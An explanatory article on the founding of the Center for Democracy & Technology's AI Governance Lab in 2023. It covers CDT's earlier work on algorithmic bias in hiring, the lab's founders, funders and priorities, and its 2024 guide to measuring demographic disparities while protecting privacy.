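# The Founding of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy &amp; Technology

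## CDT and its AI work before October 2023

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works to protect civil rights and civil liberties in the use of technology. It was founded in 1994, although *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a CDT report on language models, gives the year as 1996. On October 23, 2023, CDT announced its AI Governance Lab, a unit intended to deal directly with AI companies as well as lawmakers. By then CDT had been working on automated decisions for more than eight years.

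CDT does most of its work through policy teams that each cover a subject, such as privacy and data or free expression. Their staff testify before legislatures, comment on agency rules, file amicus briefs and write research reports, often together with other advocacy groups. CDT's Brussels office tracks European law. *Shaping the AI Systems of the Future*, a CDT newsletter from April 2023, describes the office's efforts to add a meaningful right to a remedy to the EU's AI Act.

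AI governance means the laws, standards and company practices that determine how people build, test and use AI systems. CDT came to it mainly through algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how an automated system treats or serves different groups of people. CDT repeatedly called for AI audits as a remedy. An AI audit is a structured check of a system, or of its developer's practices, against a stated standard.

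### From "Digital Decisions" to language models

In April 2015 CDT began bringing together companies, researchers, officials and civil rights advocates to draft principles for machine learning in areas such as employment, lending and policing. In its *Digital Decisions Project Description* (2015), CDT raised a concern that analysis of large data sets may never be as accurate for minorities as for the majority, because there is less information about minorities.

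The fullest product of the project was CDT's *Digital Decisions* (2018), which explains how a system can become biased without anyone intending it. The designer of a hiring model must first define a good hire. If the aim is to save money by reducing staff turnover, a good hire is someone who stays, so the model predicts length of stay. If past records show that employees who live near work stay longer, the model will mark down people from rural areas. The analytics company Evolv left distance from work out of its hiring model for fear of such an effect. Deleting race or sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other facts correlate with them. At least one tool for predicting reoffending included a question on whether an arrested person's parent had been in prison, and the answer correlates with race.

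CDT asked developers to follow four principles: fairness, explanation, auditability and reliability. It rejected publishing code and equations as a remedy, since companies would resist giving away trade secrets and most people could not find bias in the equations. The reliability principle was meant for systems whose results nobody can explain. Developers would write down the range of results they expect, test the system against it, and record how far the results fall outside it. CDT also built an interactive tool that took programmers through questions about their design choices. CDT acknowledged that the principles were "not obviously actionable" until someone adapted them to the way companies make products.

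CDT also published work in 2019 on fairness in schools' use of algorithms and student data, and in 2021 on software that monitors students' online activity. In March 2023, CDT's president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told a Senate committee that agencies were using automated systems to detect benefits fraud and decide who is eligible (*Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, 2023). Badly designed systems can lead to false accusations of fraud and leave families without the support they live on. Givens wanted government to protect people's access to basic services and their right to due process.

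In *Lost in Translation* (May 2023), Nicholas and Bhatia examined multilingual language models, which train on text in dozens or hundreds of languages so that what they learn from English can make up for scarce text in languages such as Amharic. Meta was already using one to look for harmful posts in over 100 languages. But the models also carry English associations into other languages. A model may link "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word for dove can be an insult. The more languages a model trains on, the less it captures of any one of them, a trade-off researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Improving a model's Hindi may therefore worsen its English. Developers often could not tell how bad the problem was, because they usually tested these models on benchmarks translated from English.

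Nicholas and Bhatia asked companies to disclose which languages their systems work in, limit the systems to narrow tasks, and let people appeal to a human reviewer who knows their language. They argued that governments should never use such models in decisions on matters like immigration status without oversight, and should not legally require online services to use them to moderate posts.

### How a hiring test screens out disabled applicants

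CDT's most detailed AI work was on hiring. *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020) examined the résumé screeners, software-scored video interviews, personality tests and simple video games that employers use to rank applicants.

A vendor typically develops such a test by giving it to current employees whom the employer considers successful. The vendor also collects data on their work, such as whether they meet sales quotas, and uses an algorithm to look for correlations between that data and their test results. If the good salespeople test as "optimistic", the tool scores applicants on optimism. The score in effect measures how closely an applicant resembles the employer's existing staff.

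In one vendor's game, applicants saw red and green dots and had to click only on the red ones, which supposedly measured impulsivity and attention span. A person who cannot move a mouse, or cannot tell red from green, will do badly whatever their attention span. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers to offer such applicants another way to show they can do the job, but applicants have to know they need one before they can ask for it. A color-blind person will notice the problem with the dots, but an autistic person recording a video interview may not know that software is scoring their eye contact.

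Other applicants can take a test without difficulty but score poorly because their disability affects what it measures. Autistic people in general do worse than others at matching pictures of faces to emotions, and a résumé screener may reject someone whose work history has a gap because of cancer treatment. Under the ADA, a criterion that screens out disabled people is lawful only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer must consider whether the applicant could do the job with reasonable accommodations. A memory test does not measure how well someone would manage with a calculator or an assistive device. CDT thought that scoring people in bulk was hard to reconcile with the individual assessment the law requires, and that some tools may not be fit for use at all.

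An audit may miss all of this. Vendors commonly apply the four-fifths rule, under which a test is suspect if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 applicants without disabilities pass. Of 100 disabled applicants, ten fail because they cannot operate the game, and the other 90 pass at the same 60% rate, so 54 pass. That is 90% of the rate for applicants without disabilities, so the test passes the audit even though it excluded all ten applicants who could not operate the game. Real audits are harder because many applicants do not disclose a disability, which leaves the vendor with no data to compare. CDT therefore also asked for qualitative review involving disabled experts.

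The evidence in 2020 came from the statute and from vendors' own websites and manuals, which were enough to show how exclusion can happen, but not how often it does. The U.S. Department of Justice has since taken a similar legal view, warning that hiring technologies may unlawfully discriminate against disabled applicants. CDT later had people complete digital assessments for *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), a study of disabled workers. According to GovTech's *Digitized Discrimination*, the study pointed to a variety of accessibility barriers and potentially discriminatory outcomes. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, was still warning of harm to disabled workers in 2026, in an essay in Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues' *Our Tech, Our Future*.

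### What the 2022 standards would require of an employer

In December 2022, CDT and five other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Association of People with Disabilities, published *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022), which turned general hiring principles from 2020 into something close to a draft law. The coalition thought cities and states were considering rules with very weak audit and notice requirements, and wanted to give them an alternative.

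Suppose an employer wants to buy a test. Before using it, the employer and the vendor would share a duty to have an independent auditor, licensed by the enforcement agency, examine it for each position it will serve. The auditor would:

- identify the essential functions of the job and establish that the test validly measures ability to perform them (a bare correlation with the performance of existing staff would not count);
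- test for adverse impact on any protected group, and check separately whether people with disabilities can use the test;
- look for less discriminatory ways of measuring the same ability.

If the auditor found adverse impact, the employer would have to remove it or show that no other valid method was less discriminatory. The enforcement agency would also have to approve an automated test in advance.

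Applicants would get a plain-language notice of what the test measures and how, and could choose human review instead of an automated test without being put at a disadvantage. Rejected applicants would get an explanation and a chance to correct the record, and a person would have to read the correction before the decision became final. The opt-out matters most for disabled applicants, because it protects the ten applicants in the example above without requiring anyone to detect them in the statistics.

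Audits would be repeated at least once a year, with public summaries, and employers would keep their records for five years or for as long as they used the test, whichever was longer. Employers and vendors would be jointly liable for discrimination. The coalition also wanted to ban some methods, including analysis of personality, emotional state, facial movements and tone of voice. Those bans would have taken many of the products in the 2020 report off the market.

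These proposals were demanding. A company using one test for twelve different jobs would need it audited for all twelve every year, by auditors whom a government agency would first have to license. The proposals would have no legal force unless legislators adopted them.

### The argument over priorities in autumn 2023

In June 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer arranged a first briefing for senators on the state of AI, as Axios reported in *Inside today's AI-human rights hearing* (2023). That autumn, the Senate held a series of AI Insight Forums to hear from outside experts. In late October, CDT told readers in the newsletter *AI Regulation Heats Up* to expect a White House executive order on AI the following week. The United Kingdom was to host its AI Safety Summit that week, with CDT among the civil society delegates.

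People involved in these events disagreed about which AI risks to deal with first, and some feared catastrophe. The Washington Times (2023) listed weapons of mass destruction, catastrophic cyberattacks and political destabilization among the top concerns of the Senate Judiciary Committee's AI inquiry, and Senator Jon Ossoff wanted Congress to understand the full range of risks. The argument for starting with catastrophic risks is that a single catastrophe could do more damage than years of unfair hiring and nobody could repair it afterwards, so the rules have to exist before one happens.

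Advocates of starting with present harms answered that AI had already harmed people and that remedies were already available. Givens made this argument to Ossoff's subcommittee on June 13. While many people were discussing long-term existential risks, she argued in *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), there were "concrete issues" on which Congress could act at once. Her main example was face recognition. A Georgia jail had held a man for six days after a system misidentified him. She asked Congress to require a warrant for police face recognition searches, limit them to serious crimes, and forbid arrests based on a match alone. On October 17, CDT and 86 other organizations urged congressional leaders to prioritize the ways AI was already affecting the economy and society.

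How much the two camps conflict depends on the remedy. A duty to test systems before release could serve both. But a law on dangerous pathogens and a law on hiring address separate problems, and Congress has limited time, so it matters which one it takes up first.

CDT had a preference about that order, but it did not dismiss the larger risks. In *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, presented to the Senate's forum on innovation on October 24, Givens (2023) named the biosecurity and national security risks of the most advanced models as a fit subject for legislation, along with fraud using faked audio and video. Her main point was that protecting people from AI harms is compatible with innovation. A small business owner choosing a hiring tool, for example, has no meaningful way to judge whether it discriminates, and so has little reason to trust it.

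Givens asked Congress for five things:

1. Mandatory audits or impact assessments, repeated where the system is in use, which companies could not satisfy by certifying themselves against vague standards.
2. Baseline protections for civil rights, privacy and data security.
3. Specific laws for high-risk uses.
4. Responsible use of AI by the government itself.
5. Federal research and standards work on how to evaluate and test AI systems and reduce their harms.

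The last request concerned a gap in CDT's own work. CDT had made legal and policy arguments about particular uses of AI and had explained in some technical detail how those uses go wrong, but it had much less to offer developers who accepted the arguments and wanted to know what to do next. The 2022 standards call for "reasonable and appropriate" statistical tests of adverse impact, but leave the choice of test to the auditor and the threshold to the enforcement agency. The 2020 report explains why data on disability are usually missing, but doesn't offer a way to get them. The question tool for programmers was a start, but it predated chatbots. The day after CDT announced the AI Governance Lab, Givens told the senators that no area needed innovation more urgently than methods for evaluating and testing AI systems.

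## The launch of the lab in October 2023

CDT announced the AI Governance Lab on October 23, 2023. The lab's mission was to develop technically informed ways of regulating and governing AI systems and to get companies and governments to adopt them. It would do this on behalf of the people whose lives and rights AI affects, according to *Miranda Bogen*, a profile of the lab's founding director by the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

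That Friday, CDT described three lines of work to its newsletter readers. The lab would:

- deal directly with AI companies and with multistakeholder initiatives, the forums in which companies, civil society, researchers and sometimes governments work out shared practices;
- support public interest advocates;
- guide policymakers on effective standards and best practices for AI.

The support for advocates was to consist of technical expertise, as CDT's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) explains.

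In *New public policy group forms to address AI risks*, published at the lab's launch, Biometric Update expected the lab to research AI auditing, bias mitigation and safety protocols and package the results for national lawmakers. CDT had worked on auditing and bias for years, mostly by asking legislators and agencies to impose requirements on companies. Bogen now promised "practical solutions that policymakers and industry can apply". Biometric Update counted the lab among a growing number of new Washington nonprofits and think tanks concerned with AI's risks.

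### The founders and their reasons

CDT hired two people to lead the lab, Miranda Bogen as founding director and Kevin Bankston as senior advisor. Both had worked on AI policy at Meta.

Bogen had studied political science and international technology policy. As a senior policy analyst at Upturn, a nonprofit that researches technology and civil rights, she worked on machine learning and discrimination. She also co-chaired a working group on fairness, transparency and accountability at the Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder initiative. *Miranda Bogen*, a speaker's biography from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists her as a co-author of research on discrimination in personalized advertising and on AI in hiring. At Meta, she led large efforts to measure and reduce bias in the company's AI products. She has also helped develop methods for measuring racial disparities while protecting people's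 privacy. CDT's 2020 hiring report had left a similar problem unsolved for disability.

Bankston started in digital rights on September 10, 2001, as a fellow at the American Civil Liberties Union working on online speech. The attacks the next day led him to focus on surveillance and privacy for the following decade, as he recalled in CDT's May 2024 newsletter. He spent most of that time at the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He then worked at CDT for two years as senior counsel and director of its Free Expression Project, according to New America's *Kevin Bankston*. There he helped build a coalition of companies and civil society groups that demanded more openness about the government's surveillance orders to internet and phone companies, and Congress later passed new transparency requirements. He then ran the Open Technology Institute at New America, a think tank.

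Bankston had often opposed large technology companies, including Facebook, over consumer privacy, although he sided with them on government surveillance and online speech. IAPP's *After Meta, Bankston furthers 'responsible AI development' with CDT* describes his move to Meta as a step into the "belly of the corporate beast". He founded the company's AI policy team and was one of the first leaders of its Responsible AI organization. Responsible AI teams look for and try to reduce harms, such as bias, in their own company's products. Bankston stayed at Meta for four years before returning to CDT in 2023.

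The two explained their reasons for the lab in IAPP's *How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab want to shape the policy conversation*. Bogen argued that everyone can more or less agree on high-level concepts, but that whether a rule holds developers accountable depends on how those concepts are implemented. CDT's hiring example supports her argument, since a law that only required an audit would not have helped the ten disabled applicants whom the game shut out.

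Bogen also thought that people wrongly assume AI expertise comes only from the industry building it. Advocates who cannot judge a company's technical account of its own system have to accept it or argue from principle. She wanted to give advocates that expertise, to "counterbalance that conversation and empower the broader community".

Bankston's main concern was where policymakers directed their attention, and he said regulators had to "walk and chew gum at the same time" by addressing existential concerns while staying focused on the everyday AI systems people already use. He didn't think the European Union's speed in passing its AI Act obliged the United States to hurry, saying, "I don't think it's a race." The United States might follow the same path, or it might look for another one and avoid duplicating the work.

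### Bogen's argument three weeks later

On November 13, Bogen spoke at a Brookings Institution event on the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, held at the start of the month. The transcript, *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), contains a much fuller version of her case.

Governments were by then issuing executive orders and signing international agreements, so she expected the debate to turn next to details, such as how to hold developers accountable and which tests would show that a system was safe. The companies building the technology dominated those discussions, and the lab was meant to bring in people who represented the public.

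Bogen argued that companies could take some basic steps immediately. She said few developers even disaggregated their main performance figures, that is, calculated them separately for different groups of people. A system that is right 95% of the time overall could be right 97% of the time for nine-tenths of its users but only 77% of the time for the remaining tenth, and the average would not show the difference. A developer that knows which users belong to which group can find this out without any new science.

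Bogen also wanted developers to keep internal documentation, be clear about what data they had used, and be able to trace which models were in which products. If researchers later find a fault in a model, or a way to fix one, these records can help a company identify which of its products are affected. Start-ups in particular often don't know what a risk management process looks like. She did not expect record-keeping to solve every problem, but she thought outsiders would find it very hard to understand a system if its own developer had not kept track of it.

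The summit had concentrated on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Bogen considered this too narrow, because extremely simple models could already "wreak havoc on people's lives". She also did not trust a fixed size threshold to catch the dangerous systems, because engineers work around any constraint. If the rules became burdensome at 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), she expected someone to build a model with 99 billion. However, a regulator can check a model's size before the model has harmed anyone, so her objection is strongest against using size as the only test.

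She was also worried that policymakers would become too enamored with the technical problem. She cited Duke University research on introducing software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Much of the research concerned the hospital staff, who had to accept the software and understand at least roughly how it worked before it could help. Testing the model alone would not show whether they did. CDT uses the term "sociotechnical approach" for studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

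Good tests also depend on good data. A well-known collection of hand-labeled images had been used in many kinds of computer vision systems. It included some categories that nobody would use today and others that described things nobody can see in a picture. Bogen feared that developers would make the same mistakes in the data they use to evaluate models, and so measure something other than what they intended.

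Efforts to reduce bias can cause harm. When a data set leaves some groups out, a company has a reason to collect more information about them, and Bogen said companies often did so sloppily. Her remedy for discrimination therefore raised one of CDT's oldest concerns, privacy. She wanted Congress to set baseline rules on data, but said that privacy law would also have to cover systems that act on information people never knowingly disclosed.

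Bogen expected companies to use the models behind chatbots to build agents, systems that act on a person's behalf, as developers have since done. This would return the debate to automated decisions, where many of the original concerns about AI began, and a policy written around chatbots would not address those concerns.

She was less certain about openly published models, which anyone can download and modify. She said she did not yet have a full and coherent view of the concerns about them, or know whether those concerns were new, and that CDT was bringing people together to find out.

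### Staff and advisers

The lab was small. An archived copy of CDT's staff page from June 2024, eight months after the launch, lists a leadership team of four: Bogen, Bankston, the research fellow Gabriel Nicholas and the senior technologist Hannah Quay-de la Vallee. Some of them may have joined after the launch. Nicholas had co-written *Lost in Translation*, which is about language models. CDT also hired Amy Winecoff as an AI governance fellow in 2023. CDT as a whole then had almost 50 employees.

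Four outside advisers contributed to the lab's priorities and its substantive work:

- Deb Raji, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, was a researcher in AI auditing. She had co-written studies that tested commercial face-analysis systems for differences in accuracy by race and sex.
- Rumman Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public testing of AI systems. She had earlier led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics.
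- Irene Solaiman was head of global policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models, and had previously worked at OpenAI on how to release models safely.
- Dave Willner, a fellow at Stanford, knew how companies write and enforce rules against misuse. He had headed trust and safety at OpenAI until the summer of 2023 and had worked on content rules at Facebook.

The committee's experience suited the launch topics because it covered both testing from outside a company and decisions made within one. The lab also took advice from a committee member who then worked for an AI company. All four members served in a personal capacity.

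### The lab and CDT's other teams

CDT already had people working on AI in almost every part of the organization. Givens wrote in the annual report that when someone asks who at CDT works on AI, she answers "Everyone." In 2023 one team surveyed teachers about software that monitors students, another worked on faked images in elections, and another pressed the Department of Labor over electronic surveillance of workers.

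Each of those teams starts from a setting, such as a school or a workplace, and the rights people have in it, whereas the lab started from the AI system and methods that might apply in many settings. For example, if an employer uses an automated test, CDT's workers' rights staff could argue for a law that requires the employer to have it audited. The lab could work on how an auditor should measure bias when applicants have not disclosed their race or disability, and a bank or a benefits agency could use the same method.

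The two kinds of work overlapped in practice. Both involved advising policymakers, and the audits that Givens asked the Senate to require on October 24 were also one of the lab's launch topics. In a later, undated email, CDT assigned best practices for companies and governments to the lab, and legal protections to the policy teams. But it also described the lab as contributing to a European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the elections team as working directly with AI companies. Technical method therefore distinguished the lab's work from the policy teams' better than audience did, because a policy team could call for a bias test without having to design it.

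### Money and independence

Biometric Update named the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment as funders of the lab at launch. CDT's annual report adds the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Neither source gives the lab's budget or the amount each foundation contributed. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* records a 2023 grant of $750,000 over 36 months for CDT's general support, which CDT could spend on the lab or on other work.

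The lab was also part of an organization that takes money from the companies it meant to influence. The annual report gives CDT's U.S. income for 2023, before audit, as follows:

| Source | Amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | $4,756,006 | 52% |
| Corporations | $2,670,723 | 29% |
| Events | $1,115,300 | 12% |
| Court settlement funds and other | $286,966 | 3% |
| Individuals | $230,385 | 3% |
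| Total | $9,059,381 | |

Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, is listed separately among donors of at least $100,000, along with Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Meta and WhatsApp together gave at least $600,000, more than 6% of CDT's income. Anthropic is in a tier that starts at $5,000, and OpenAI is not on the donor list. Some of the events income also came from companies, which sponsor CDT's annual benefit, Tech Prom.

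Companies also had a place in CDT's governance. Microsoft's chief privacy officer, Julie Brill, sat on the board. The advisory council included employees of Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but also people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the federation of American labor unions.

Public Knowledge, another Washington digital rights group, has similar funders. Its *2023 Annual Giving From Major Supporters & Sponsors* (2025) shows that it received at least $100,000 each from Google, Meta and Microsoft in the same year. InfluenceWatch's profile *Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT)*, which classes CDT as left-wing, lists Amazon and Google among CDT's largest donors. Nobody appears to have published criticism of the lab itself over such funding or its founders' time at Meta.

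An organization that depends on a company for part of its income may hesitate to make demands that would cost the company a great deal. Foundation grants for the lab reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the lab shares CDT's president and board. People who have spent years inside a company may also come to accept its view of what is feasible.

Bogen and Bankston presented their time at Meta as an advantage. Bankston said it had taught him how best to support the AI ethics advocates inside companies, whose task is to change their leaders' minds. An outside group that knows which records a company keeps, and who has to approve a change, can ask for something specific. Bogen's remarks at Brookings lend this some support. Her complaints about missing documentation and average scores concerned developers' everyday work and were unflattering to the industry. She also brought up the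 privacy scandals over Alexa even though Amazon was a donor, but she did not criticize Meta.

A dispute in 2024 shows how hard it can be to tell from a position alone whether donors influenced it. Bankston helped build a coalition of civil society and academic experts against new restrictions on publishing large AI models. He argued that such restrictions could threaten free speech, competition and security. Meta, a CDT donor, stood to gain if he succeeded, because it was then publishing its Llama models for anyone to download. But Bankston had been defending online speech since 2001, and Google, which was in the same published donor tier as Meta, kept its most capable models closed.

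## The first year of work and the guide to measuring bias

In May 2024 the lab published *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide of about 120 pages that CDT called the lab's "first major report". The guide addressed a problem that CDT's 2020 hiring report had left open. To check whether a system treats groups differently, a tester has to know who belongs to which group, but often nobody has that information.

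Organizations lack demographic data (information on traits such as race, sex, age or disability) for several reasons. US employers and mortgage lenders must give applicants a chance to report these traits, but applicants can decline. In other consumer lending, the law forbids lenders to ask. Technology companies can ask, but worry that users will distrust the question. Users have reason to, because leaks and misuse of such data have led to discrimination and violence.

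Meanwhile, lawmakers were starting to demand bias tests. In its review of the guide, IAPP pointed to a Colorado bill that would require companies to avoid algorithmic discrimination in decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Privacy laws were also tightening, and some made no exception for bias testing.

Bogen argued that missing data did not excuse a company from testing or entitle it to collect sensitive data carelessly. She separated the question of how to detect differences between groups from the question of how to protect the people in the data, which people often treat as one. A company can choose a detection method and then add safeguards that suit that method.

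### Asking people and guessing

A company first has to decide which groups to compare. Broad categories can hide differences within them, and narrow ones may contain too few people to analyze. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools but lets auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. That can remove Native American applicants from the results.

Experts prefer asking people directly, because the answers reflect how people see themselves. LinkedIn invites its American users to fill in a voluntary survey, and YouTube has surveyed its creators. But response rates are usually low, and some groups decline more often than others, partly because earlier data collection harmed them. The results may therefore be misleading. Microsoft found that disabled people were open to sharing data if it would help disabled people, and were most comfortable when disability organizations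 took part in collecting it. Payment can raise response rates, but it can also look like exploitation. When a contractor offered Māori speakers $45 an hour for voice recordings, advocates of Māori control over data objected, saying they would rather build their own tools.

If too few people answer demographic questions, a company can guess the answers. Airbnb had an outside partner record users' perceived race to see whether hosts rejected guests of some races more often. This was the right measure because hosts who discriminate act on the race they perceive. In other settings, perceived race is a poor substitute for how people identify themselves. Health research has found error rates of up to 66% when comparing observers' judgments with patients' own answers.

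Lenders, health care providers and government agencies often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial makeup of people who share a person's surname, then adjusts for the makeup of the area where the person lives. In Bogen's example, the result for one surname and zip code is a 73% chance that the person is white, 22% Black, 4% Asian or Pacific Islander and 1% Hispanic. Analysts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, use these probabilities directly in their statistics. Meta instead assigned each person to a group if the probability of belonging to it passed 50%, so it would have counted this person as white.

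### What wrong labels do to the result

An invented example shows how much such errors matter. Two equally large groups apply for loans, and a bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The true gap is 20 points. The bank has to guess who belongs to which group, and its method mislabels 10% of each group at random. One-tenth of the people it labels A are therefore really in B, and the other way around:

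- measured approval rate for A: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%
- measured approval rate for B: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%

If the true rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, and the method mislabels 10% of each group, the 20-point gap appears as 16 points. If the method mislabels 20% of each group, the measured rates are 56% and 44%, and the gap appears as 12 points. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the share of people with the wrong label. At 25%, the measured rates are 55% and 45%. Group B's rate is then 82% of group A's, so the bank would pass the four-fifths rule, although the true figure is 67%.

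Errors that are not random can make a gap look larger than it is. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the method labels everyone in A correctly but recognizes only the half of B who live in segregated neighborhoods, labeling the rest as A. The bank approves 30% of the half labeled B and 50% of the half labeled A. The measured approval rates are then 57% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 27 points.

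Bogen cites research that found errors in both directions and research suggesting that such estimates are still "directionally informative". The first example is consistent with this, because random errors leave the sign of the gap unchanged as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A company can check its method on people whose group it knows. Meta used a paid panel for this, and the US Treasury used North Carolina voter records, which include race. If the errors are random, dividing the measured gap by (1 − 2*e*) gives the true gap.

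Guessing people's identities can harm them even when the guesses are accurate. A wrong guess misrepresents a person, and a correct one may expose something they wanted to keep private. Sexual orientation, gender identity and some disabilities are invisible, and where the law punishes an identity, a guess can put someone in physical danger. Bogen thought that even a careful method developed with the community concerned might encourage less scrupulous people to imitate it.

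She accepted some guessing of people's traits, because regulators have long relied on estimates of race to enforce civil rights law. She advised extreme caution with traits that lack this history or that nobody can observe, and opposed new machine learning methods for guessing unless the affected parties clearly agreed. She was more hopeful about estimates for whole populations. Meta's version of BISG, for example, estimates race and immediately adds up the results, without storing any individual guesses. This reduces the risk of exposure, but the method still sorts people into categories they did not choose, and strict privacy laws may treat even a momentary guess as a use of personal data.

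### Measuring without labeling individuals

Other methods avoid assigning anyone to a group. An analyst can compare loan approvals in majority-Black and majority-white zip codes without assuming the race of any applicant. Bogen calls a zip code used this way a surrogate characteristic. The comparison can reveal a pattern that probably affects Black applicants, but it misses those who live in majority-white areas. Analysts can also easily end up labeling the majority-Black zip codes "Black" on a chart, which turns the comparison back into a guess about individuals.

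A company can also match its records with an outside source that already contains demographic data. Matching usually relies on names or addresses, so it can fail more often for people with hyphenated surnames or in communities where many people share a few names. Bogen advised companies and governments not to buy sensitive data from data brokers, even for a good purpose.

Software can also search for clusters of people for whom a system works badly, even when no one knows what those people have in common. Amazon researchers did this with speakers for whom the Alexa assistant worked poorly. A company can try to improve results for the worst-served cluster, but the clusters may be unstable or meaningless, and they may not correspond to any group that civil rights law protects.

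Bogen describes five more methods, some of which test how a system handles words and images instead of what happens to its users:

| Method | How it works | What it can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Testers give a language model phrases that name different groups | Whether mentioning a group changes the output | Misses groups and wordings the testers did not think of |
| Labels on content | Reviewers or software label people in images by apparent traits, such as skin tone | Whether image software works worse for some appearances | Labels are unreliable, and appearance does not establish identity |
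| Synthetic data | Testers submit fictitious applications that differ only in a name or trait | Whether that trait changes the decision | If a model generated the data, its biases mix with those of the system under test |
| Exploratory analysis | Analysts look for patterns in a system's mistakes | Errors that clearly affect one community | The link to a protected group may be unclear |
| Qualitative research | Researchers interview and observe the people a system affects | Harms that nobody thought to measure | Cannot establish how common a harm is, and takes time and money |

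The last two can uncover a problem without any demographic data. Reviewers of Meta's conduct during violence in Jerusalem in 2021 found that Instagram had mistaken mentions of the Al-Aqsa mosque for references to a similarly named organization on the company's list of dangerous groups. They concluded that the error had probably harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. Researchers studying predictive policing in Delhi found that the data overstated crime in slums and that the police did not understand the system.

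The guide offers only partial solutions for measuring bias against disabled people, a problem CDT had already encountered in hiring. Names and addresses do not reveal whether someone is disabled, so there is no equivalent of BISG. A vendor could invite applicants to disclose a disability, with help from disability organizations. It could also check whether people who use accessibility features have more trouble with a test, or interview disabled applicants. None of these methods would reliably give the vendor the pass rate for all disabled applicants, which a conventional audit needs.

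### Limiting the privacy risk

When Meta surveyed Instagram users about race through an outside firm, it first replaced each user's internal ID with a random one. It kept the table linking the two IDs separate, so the firm could not connect an answer to an account. Software then split each answer cryptographically among several outside institutions, none of which could read it alone.

The institutions could still produce statistics together through secure multi-party computation. In a simplified version with two institutions, 1 means a person belongs to a group and 0 means they do not. The software splits a 1 into two random-looking numbers, such as 37 and −36, and gives one to each institution. Each institution adds up the numbers it holds, and the sum of the two totals is the number of people in the group. The method needs a lot of computing power and expertise, and is hard to explain to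 users. It also cannot correct for people who never answered.

Published results can expose people too, for example if a table covers only two members of a group. Meta's BISG tool gives no result for a group that small. A stronger protection, differential privacy, adds random noise to the data so that nobody can learn much about one person from the totals. But the noise distorts results for small groups most. Five extra approvals raise the approval rate of a group of 1,000 people by half a percentage point, but that of a group of 20 by 25 points. In a system for reducing racial disparities in ad delivery, Meta had to merge Native American, Asian, Pacific Islander and multiracial users into a single category to keep its privacy guarantee. Such a category could hide a disparity that affected only Native Americans.

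Companies can also restrict internal access to the data. At Airbnb, only an anti-discrimination team can see the data on perceived race. This prevents the engineers who build a model from comparing versions for bias as they work, so testing tends to come late, when fewer fixes are possible. An outside custodian could hold the data instead. In a British survey, 65% of respondents were comfortable with this, and they trusted consumer rights organizations most and technology companies least. Apple tested a design that leaves the data on users' devices and combines results with added noise.

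Deleting data early limits the damage from a leak. Airbnb and Meta chose to keep individual data for 30 days, and the Partnership on AI recommends at most 90. But a company that deletes its data has to collect it again for the next audit, and CDT's 2022 hiring standards would require an audit every year.

Consent is harder to settle. Participants in discussions at the Partnership on AI strongly favored asking users to opt in. Bogen valued that control, but pointed out that results may be misleading if some communities opt in less than others. The EU's AI Act, which does not rely on consent alone, allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

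### Recommendations and evidence

Bogen asked companies to involve affected communities from the start, including in deciding what counts as fair. She also advised them to avoid storing sensitive data in a form that anyone can easily link to individuals, to combine several safeguards, and to tell the public what they are measuring and how.

She wanted regulators to expect companies to make reasonable efforts to test even without complete data, and to state which methods they accept. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had set a precedent by publishing details of how it uses BISG to check for discrimination in lending, and the method became a norm in the financial industry. Regulators could also use these methods in their own investigations. Congress or the agencies might need to reconsider rules that forbid collecting demographic data, while also strengthening privacy protections.

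The guide surveys methods and companies' published accounts of using them. Bogen did not compare the methods on the same system, so a company can learn from the guide what kinds of error to expect, but not how large they will be in its own case. Many of the examples come from Meta, and she discloses that she worked on some of those projects. IAPP found the guide clear and useful, but would have liked it to cover independent bodies that set common standards for bias testing and perhaps also hold the data.

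### Social science and documentation

The same month, the lab published *Applying Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Governance in Practice* (Bogen and Winecoff, 2024), a short guide to the approach that Bogen had defended at Brookings. The guide collects examples from each stage of development and draws ten recommendations from them. For instance, if a company asks people to label household objects in photos but offers only objects common in rich homes, the resulting model will work badly in much of the world. Someone who studies how people live could notice the problem before training begins.

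The guide's main conclusion was that AI companies already employ social scientists but consult them too late, often placing them in separate ethics or compliance teams with little power to change a product. It recommended that these experts help choose the measures used to decide whether a product is ready, and that companies be prepared not to release it. The examples make the advice concrete but do not establish that companies following it cause less harm. CDT coordinated the guide with the research institute Data & Society, where Oduro and Kneese (2024) similarly argued to governments that technical assessments alone are not enough.

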